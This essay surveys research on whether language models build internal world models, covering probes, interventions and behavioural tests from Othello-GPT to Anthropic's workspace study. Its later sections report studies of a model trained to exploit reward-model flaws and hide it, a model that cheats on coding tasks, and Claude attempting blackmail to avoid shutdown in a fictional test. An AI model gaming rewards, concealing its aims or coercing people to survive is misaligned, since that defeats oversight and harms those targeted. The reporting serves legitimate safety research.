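Othello-GPT is a very clean counterexample to the mechanism claim, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim as a general statement about next-token prediction. Anyone who argues that a system trained only to predict sequences cannot, for that reason, represent what the sequences are about has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to Othello-GPT. Nanda, who did as much as anyone to strengthen the result, wrote in an online discussion of his work that he personally doesn't care all that much about the world-model angle. He was more interested in the finding that networks store features in a linear form that researchers can read and edit. He considers Othello-GPT very clear evidence that a world model is possible, and calls whether it happens in practice "a whole other question", although he thinks it clearly does a bit.

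The loss function helps to explain why a network trained on a board game is so likely to learn to represent the board. In the 4×4 position above, white has three legal moves and there are eleven empty squares. If legal moves are chosen at random, a network that tracks only which squares are empty can do no better than give each a probability of 1/11, for a loss of ln 11, or about 2.40. A network that also tracks who owns each disc can give 1/3 to each legal move, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. It can't improve on that, because the moves are random. Nearly everything a network can learn from such data is the state of the board, and tracking it reduces the loss at almost every token.

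Training on ordinary text puts less pressure on a model to represent any one subject, because the text covers countless subjects. A model trained on the web sees some chess games, but predicting them correctly lowers its average loss only slightly, and using its parameters for something else may lower it more. Othello-GPT had more parameters than it needed, whereas a language model never has enough for everything in its data. Ordinary text also defines the state of the world less precisely. Sixty moves determine an Othello board exactly, while a news report or a novel leaves most of its world unstated and may be wrong about the rest. Karvonen similarly points out that chess, as a rule-based system, lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

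Language models are also harder to study. In Othello, researchers knew what to look for and could check every square against the true board. Even so, the first team looked for black and white pieces, when the network was tracking which pieces belonged to the current player and which to the opponent. For most of what people write about, nobody has a comparable list of things to check. Only experiments on language models can therefore establish how often they form world models, and of what. As a first step, Li and colleagues suggested looking for a board inside language models whose training data happened to include records of games.

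## Evidence from inside large language models: places, dates and planning ahead

Places and dates are among the few subjects in ordinary text that researchers can check as exactly as the squares of an Othello board, because every city has coordinates and every book has a publication year. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used these facts to look for a literal map of the world inside a language model. Their study is the source of the "space neurons" and "time neurons" that Rosenberg cites, and it set off a dispute about how much a successful probe proves.

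### Probing Llama-2 for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark worked mainly with Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compiled six lists of names, each with a location or a date. They ran every name through the model, saved the activations at its last token and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. If $A$ holds the activations, one row per name, and $Y$ holds the true values, the probe's weights are

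$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on names left out of its training data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

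| List | Names | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

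The fit improved with model size on every list. A nonlinear probe did hardly any better than a linear one. Asking the model for a place's location before naming the place made almost no difference to the fit, so the model seems to retrieve the location whenever it reads the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

A high score doesn't prove that the model has a map, though. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the latitude of each country's centre during its own training and predict that latitude for every place in the country. The probe would score well on the world list, but the countries' locations would be stored in the probe, not in the model.

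Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training the probe without any places from one country, then using it to predict where those places were. A probe that relied on country labels could not locate a country missing from its training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. For New York boroughs it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly mattered (0.115 against 0.119), perhaps because a missing century lies on a line between two others.

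For countries left out of its training, the probe usually predicted a position in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model itself represents relative position and that the probe memorises how to convert this into latitude and longitude. They admit that broader labels could produce the same result. For example, if the model had a feature for "Western Europe", the probe could place France roughly correctly even if the model represented no coordinates.

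Another worry about this study, raised by Li and colleagues, is that word counts already contain rough geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that earlier attempts to recover coordinates from word counts covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. In Garg's terms, this suggests the floor is low, although a proper floor would have to come from the same 39,585 places.

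### What simpler models also contain

An early version of the Llama-2 study spread widely on the social network X, where people took it to show that language models are more than stochastic parrots. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, replied that one can find meaningful patterns inside models that nobody suspects of understanding anything. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that is not limited to specific tasks.)

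For their first demonstration, they took places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, in countries from the top ten of the FIFA football rankings. They added random noise to the coordinates, included many meaningless columns, and fed everything into a small, untrained network with one hidden layer and random parameters. A linear probe on its activations still recovered a rough map of the world.

Altmeyer and colleagues' next example used no neural network. They applied principal component analysis to the daily interest rates on US government bonds of different maturities. This standard method compresses a table of numbers into a few columns that preserve most of the variation. The first column tracked the general level of rates. The second tracked the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to predict recessions, but nobody concludes from this that the method understands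 the economy.

Altmeyer and colleagues then probed FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to label sentences from the US central bank as favouring high or low interest rates. The probes could predict inflation from the model's activations about as well as a simple forecast based on past values. To see what the probes had detected, they wrote sentences about rising and falling prices, and similar sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds. The probe predicted higher inflation for growing bird populations and lower inflation for shrinking ones, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for prices.

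The untrained network is a poor analogy for Llama-2 because the network received the coordinates as input. Llama-2 receives only a name, and nothing in the letters of "Los Angeles" gives the city's latitude, so the information must come from training. Altmeyer and colleagues respond that the training data very probably included coordinates, or things closely correlated with them. That is likely, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 has no map, since it explains how the model could have learned one.

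The bird sentences are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on probes. The inflation probe was probably detecting something like "a quantity is going up", which in central bank statements usually means prices. Researchers couldn't have learned this from its accuracy on those statements. The test doesn't settle what FOMC-RoBERTa itself represents, because the probe was trained only on central bank sentences and didn't need to distinguish prices from birds. But it shows that researchers can be wrong about what a probe detects even when the probe predicts well.

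Altmeyer and colleagues criticize claims about general intelligence and say they don't object to the methods themselves. Their examples show that probes can easily extract information from a model, but, as with Othello-GPT, only interventions can show that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark also make this distinction when they introduce their probes.

### Editing places, dates and directions

The Llama-2 study contains a few interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some whose activity closely followed the location or date of whatever the model was reading about. They then fixed one of the time neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", where the next token gives the decade. Changing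 this one neuron could change the predicted decade in all three cases.

They also switched off four neurons, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions worsened most in a set of Wikipedia articles. Without one of the space neurons, the loss on the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna rose by 1.97, which means the model gave the word about a seventh of its previous probability. This shows that the neuron matters for some geographical predictions, but the results cover only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, so they don't measure its average importance.

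The time neuron is a small but real example of a model using information it represents. There is less evidence that the model uses its map of places, because none of these edits moved a place on it. A convincing test would shift a city's internal position and check whether the model gave it different neighbours or a different climate. Gurnee and Tegmark say they conjecture, but do not show, that such representations belong to a fuller causal model of the world.

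Interventions were a larger part of *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly. When the researchers compressed the probes' directions to three dimensions, opposites such as left and right pointed in nearly opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" gave roughly the direction for "above and right". The full activations were much less tidy, with "in front" and "behind" almost at right angles.

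To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the activations at the last token and asked the model where the object was. They ran 100 trials for each direction. The answer matched the added direction in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind", which is 74.3% overall.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The relation is a word in the prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting that word, and the representation may not be "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense. Adding an "above" direction just before the model names a direction may simply make the word "above" more likely. In the Othello experiments, researchers changed a disc and saw the legal moves change, which is a consequence of the edit rather than a restatement of it. An equivalent test here would move the cup and then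 ask about a book that stands on its left. Tehenan and colleagues note that they studied only fixed positions and only one type of model.

### Intermediate steps and rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Stronger evidence of use came from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was then selling to the public. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons do using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others to diagram the steps leading to the answer. Because the diagram describes the second network, they treated it as a hypothesis and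 tested it by suppressing or boosting the same features in Claude itself.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The spatial study did not show an edit changing the model's answer in this way. Claude also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as a memorised association would provide, and the two routes worked in parallel.

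In another case, the researchers noticed that a feature that helps Claude add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year next. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was computing a date from a volume number with the same component it uses for sums, which is hard to describe as a pattern of which tokens appear together.

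The finding that attracted most attention was evidence that Claude plans rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

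Several interventions indicate that these features shape the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The edit changed the last word only if they made it at the line break. It also affected words in the middle of the line, such as the "like" that sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

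That line no longer rhymes. Claude wrote a sensible sentence leading to the inserted word but did not correct the broken rhyme. The experiment therefore shows that the model chooses a word in advance and writes towards it, but gives less reason to think that the model checks whether the word serves the overall aim.

Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the result as contrary to the belief that models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. The result does contradict the idea that a model never represents anything beyond the next word, but it is compatible with training on next-word prediction, because a network that anticipates how a line of verse will end can better predict the words that lead up to the ending.

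Lindsey and colleagues report finding planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features missed the planned words in the rest or because Claude doesn't always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample, so the study shows that these mechanisms occur but not how common they are.

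### The 2026 workspace study

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to look for unspoken concepts without training a substitute network. The method identifies which words a given activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

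Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the model's vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to this vector will alter the vectors in the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

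Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual conversion from final vectors to words produces a ranked list of words. Averaging across prompts removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that the activation would favour in general. Each word also has its own direction in the activations, so researchers can swap one concept for another by exchanging the amounts of the two directions in an activation.

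When the model is prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, a swap to a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

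The researchers also tested whether one edit changes many facts. They swapped France for China and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the correct answer for China each time. This is close to the experiment that the 2023 map lacked, although it changes which country the model is dealing with, not where that country lies. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the right answer rank first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens.

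This independent method reproduced the rhyme result. For a couplet whose first line ends in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made Claude write "morning light" instead, so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish, and the lens displayed "Spanish" about equally often whatever task they gave it. They then swapped the representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude now said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same representation determined the answer in some tasks and had no detectable effect in others. A probe alone could not have distinguished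 these cases, because it detects decodable information whether or not the model uses it.

Another test also suggests that most of what lets a probe decode a concept may contribute little to the model's reasoning. The researchers built a probe-like direction for each unspoken step and split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part carried only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading back into the lens directions.

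The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers. Claude could still write fluently, judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of this intervention, and its translations and sonnets became worse than the smaller model's. Fluent text evidently doesn't require this kind of internal reasoning. That supports Bender and colleagues' point that readers shouldn't infer much from fluency, even though the unedited model is not the kind of system they described.

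The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which information becomes consciously accessible when many processes can read it from a shared workspace. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes invited responses from two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Anthropic's researchers claim only that some functions are similar in language models and the brain. They point out that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrent loops, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

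The lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and its developers believe it captures only part of the underlying structure. Anthropic studied its own models, whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect. But readouts are available for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them.

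### Facts, plans and lasting goals

The Dallas and France experiments show that models represent facts, which can serve many different tasks. The rhyme experiments show that models plan the next few words, choosing something to write and adjusting the words that lead up to it. Such a plan has no further use once the line is finished. Goal-directedness in the risk argument requires a lasting goal, meaning an outcome that the model works towards in many unrelated conversations, changing its methods to suit the circumstances. Neither knowledge of geography nor skill at rhyming implies such a goal.

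Researchers have found something like a lasting goal inside a model, but only after training the model to have it. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The supposed flaws included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model began adding such verses without being directly trained to, which suggests a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just separate habits.

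Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represents the flaws. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts when the dialogue format was removed. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. But the model recommended chocolate mainly through a direct connection from anything to do with recipes, so even a deliberately implanted goal had partly become an automatic response.

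*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports matching evidence. In the model with the implanted goal, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the user asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without that goal. This shows that a language model can have a persistent goal that affects its behaviour, and that researchers can sometimes detect it, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such goals.

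Words in the lens don't prove an intention either. In a second specially trained model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began to answer harmless coding requests. The same words were already common at an earlier stage, when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. At that stage, the words may have reflected what the model had read more than any goal it had.

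The closest result for an ordinary production model comes from a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as Claude read about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". Claude didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words that marked the situation as a test, Claude attempted blackmail in 13.

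In those 13 runs, the model chose a means of securing its own survival. But the scenario supplied both the threat and the opportunity, so we can't tell from this result whether Claude pursues survival anywhere else. No study described here has found a lasting goal in a model that researchers had not specifically trained to have undesirable aims. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the lens misses many concepts, and its developers warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might not pass through the workspace.

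## Tests of behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

Probes and interventions work only if researchers can read a network's activations and know what to look for. Behaviour is easier to test, but it reveals little about mechanism unless the task differs from the training data. For example, if a network that gives directions has learned a street map, a forced detour should reduce its accuracy much less than if it relies on surface statistics.

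When a language model succeeds at a task where the training data offer no shortcut, its success is hard to explain without some kind of world model. Failure is weaker evidence against a world model because it can have several causes. For example, the chess test described in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) requires a model to write out the position that follows from a list of moves. The model may get the format wrong even if it has tracked the board correctly.

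### Two metrics on a street with four junctions

The usual behavioural check is whether a network's top prediction is a legal move, as Li and colleagues tested with Othello-GPT. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how weak this check can be. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

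They propose two stricter metrics for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A street with four junctions is enough to show how the metrics work.

```
west    A --- B --- C --- D    east
```

A taxi at A can only go east, and a taxi at D can only go west. A taxi at B or C can go either way. Starting from A, the rides "east, east, west" and "east, west, east" both end at B. A taxi's legal moves depend only on its location, so the same continuations are legal after both rides.

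The sequence compression metric tests whether the network's predictions are consistent with this. Vafa and colleagues take two rides that end at the same junction and have the same destination. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first ride, using only turns it gives a probability above 1%. They then check whether every turn also gets more than 1% after the second ride, and count a single exception as a failure. If the network allows "east, east" after one ride to B but not after the other, it is treating B as two different junctions.

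Sequence distinction covers the opposite error, treating two junctions as one. B and C have the same legal next turns, so a single prediction can't distinguish them, but "east, east" is legal from B and runs off the end of the street from C. Let $T$ be the set of shortest sequences that are legal from B but not from C, and let $N$ be the sequences that the network allows after a ride to B but not after a ride to C. Then

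$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap N|}{|T|}$$

Among sequences of two turns, $T$ contains only "east, east", so a network that allows that sequence at both junctions has a recall of 0. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing sequences that really do distinguish the two junctions.

### Taxi rides and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues applied these metrics to networks trained on rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to simulate traffic, and a third from random walks. On trips outside its training data, the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all the next turns the three networks predicted were legal, and linear probes could read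 the taxi's current junction from the networks' activations with 91% to 99% accuracy.

The new metrics, on which a perfect score is 1, gave different results. Vafa and colleagues also applied them to the two Othello networks from 2022, one trained on championship games and the other on random games.

| Network | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
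| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games, which provided the cleanest evidence from interventions, also does very well on these tests. The one trained on championship games fails the compression test completely. Random play covers many positions that good players avoid, so a network trained on it is more likely to learn all the rules.

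Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks off course. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal move picked at random. In the taxi rides, they made sure a route to the destination remained. The table shows the percentage of rides or games the network completed without an illegal move.

| Network | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
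| Taxi, shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that a single detour was almost always enough to make a ride fail. Rides in the shortest-route training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such rides would have no detour, which is close to the 69% that succeeded.

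In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets caused a similar fall, to 67%. But the experiment changed turns and closed no streets. Changing 1% of turns did not affect the network trained on random walks, and with detours at 75% of turns it still completed 74% of its rides.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by that network's rides. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct rides at the rate the network made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

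Their last test used language models available in 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21.

### A good map that the network uses unreliably

Behaviour alone can't show whether the random-walk network's internal map is wrong or the network uses a correct map badly. To find out, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's activations. They could identify 99.6% of the junctions with at least 90% accuracy. A linear probe also predicted the destination of 89% of legal moves from junctions left out of its training data.

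The network used this map. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues took a taxi one move from its goal and edited the activations to place it at another junction, also one move away, that required a different turn. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers inserted a random junction instead.

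The network's errors came mainly from losing track of where the taxi was. It stores over 4,500 junctions as directions in a vector of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current junction is weak, noise can make another junction's signal stronger than it, and the network may then predict a turn that is legal there but not at the current junction. The signal is weakest when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data, but 5.4% of rides like those used to reconstruct the map.

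Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of rides that ended at the same junction. The activations gave the correct junction for both rides in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The network made its errors later, during the continuations. When the researchers moved the goal farther away but left the first part of the rides unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore partly measures how difficult the rest of the ride is. Strengthening the signal for the correct junction after every move raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

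The successful probes and the failed behavioural tests are compatible, because the network has an accurate map but can't reliably track its position on it during long, unusual rides. This defence doesn't work for the network trained on shortest routes, where Vafa and colleagues' original interpretation still looks right. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of that network's junctions with the same accuracy, and it completed none of the rides in their hardest detour test.

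The training data made the largest difference, though changing the training objective also helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network that also had to predict its own next internal state, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary one. People write with a purpose, so ordinary text resembles championship games more than random walks, which is a reason to expect gaps in what language models learn. But there is far more text than championship games, and Karvonen's chess results show that records of purposeful play can be enough for a model to learn to represent the board accurately.

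### Planetary orbits without gravity

If a network has a world model, it should also learn new tasks about the same world quickly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a network trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. In the 17th century, Kepler had also predicted orbits very well, by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

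$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues tested which kind of knowledge the network had by fine-tuning it to predict the force on a planet. If its predictions of orbits already relied on masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this task. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. This produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The data were sufficient to recover Newton's law, because a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities did so in all five samples. They conclude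 that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 2025 result partly to the study's design. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned every bin its own random starting vector, so the network first had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't have calculated the force. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. With these changes, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the force.

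The equation of motion shows why the limit matters. If $\vec{r}_t$ is a planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is a short time step and $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity, then

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\frac{\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The last term is the effect of gravity. A network needs this term to predict the next position if it receives only the latest ones, but a long stretch of the orbit lets it continue the ellipse instead. Different world models can therefore produce accurate predictions, and a network that fails a test for one may still have another. The 2025 result shows that a transformer can predict orbits well without learning Newton's explanation, but it doesn't show that transformers can't learn it.

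Vafa and colleagues found a similar mixture when they fine-tuned Othello networks on new tasks. In one test, they gave board positions arbitrary labels and checked whether a network assigned the same label when different sequences of moves led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this measure, no better than an untrained one at 0.708. The trained network also tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves, much as a network on the four-junction street might confuse B with C. But training on Othello helped with a more natural question, whether black or white had more discs, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. The network had learned something useful about the board, though it didn't always use the board for new tasks.

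The researchers also ran a small test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without being told that these were forces, and had to predict the other 440 values. Most of the results were poor. The models' training text covers Newtonian physics, so they probably did poorly because they didn't recognise when to apply it.

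### Rules for invented languages

Another difficulty in testing language models is that their training data may already contain something close to the answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Julia Witte Zimmerman and colleagues at the University of Vermont tried to avoid this by inventing rules that make familiar word patterns point to the wrong output. They described the rules in English without giving examples of correct answers. They also searched eight collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

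Zimmerman and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, OLMo 2, and Qwen3 with and without written-out thinking. Their preprint covers three families of rules, and each model produced 50 outputs per rule. They counted a result as a success if the outputs moved in the direction the rule predicted, even if the model made mistakes.

The first family of tests checks whether models merely repeat what is in the prompt. One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English but asked for an ordinary English story. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up a median of about 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first case and 57% in the second. Llama's figures were 0 and 0.04%, a difference that could be due to chance.

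For the second family, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb in a text and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version of the rule required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original. Neighbouring words in ordinary text tend to be related, so this instruction works against a strong statistical pattern. All five models chose less similar verbs under the stricter rule.

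The third family involves translating between two invented systems with about 15 rules that apply at once. The ending "-qw", for instance, marks the past tense in the first system but the future in the second, so copying it changes the meaning. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but this is a weak baseline, because copying fragments of the prompt could also beat it.

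A harder version closes this loophole by using mainly digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical character patterns, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 with thinking also produced some translations that matched the answer exactly, which is much harder to attribute to copying.

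Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They claim that some of the outputs require abstraction based on the meaning of the instructions, but they explicitly do not claim human-like understanding or reasoning. They looked only at outputs, so they can't identify the representations responsible. They also accept that there is no sharp boundary between surface patterns and abstract ones.

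The evidence is good enough to reject the view that surface patterns explain everything a language model does, but it is uneven. Llama, a base model without later fine-tuning, was the closest of the five to the systems Bender and colleagues described, and it provided the weakest evidence. Qwen3 did no better than GPT-4o on the hardest translations when its thinking was switched off, but the same parameters gave very different results when it could write out intermediate steps.

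### Fragility and risk

A fragile world model makes an AI system less reliable on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and the system can't recover from them, then it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% per step.

Real systems don't follow this formula exactly. The random-walk taxi network recovered from many errors by using its recent positions, but its errors also became more common on long rides, where conditions least resembled its training. A plan to escape human control would probably also be long, and would involve situations absent from any system's training. Fragility is therefore a reason to assign a lower probability to both the premise of great capability and the success of such a plan.

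Unreliability is less of a safeguard against misuse, because a person can check the output and try again. A system that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Such a system may be reliable enough for misuse where failures have little consequence and successes are easy to recognise.

Fragility also makes behaviour harder to predict when conditions change, which could increase risk. The taxi network trained on shortest routes was nearly perfect on new trips of the usual kind, and those results gave no sign that it would usually fail after a single detour. Safety testing has the same weakness. Developers observe a system in test conditions and infer how it will behave elsewhere, but the inference fails if the behaviour depends on a picture of the situation that becomes inaccurate outside the test. An agent that has lost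 track of which computer it is working on could delete the wrong files while trying to follow its instructions. Such accidents don't require divergent goals. Most would probably be limited in scale, since a confused system is also bad at overcoming people who try to stop it, but they could still be serious if the system controls something dangerous or acts faster than people can respond.

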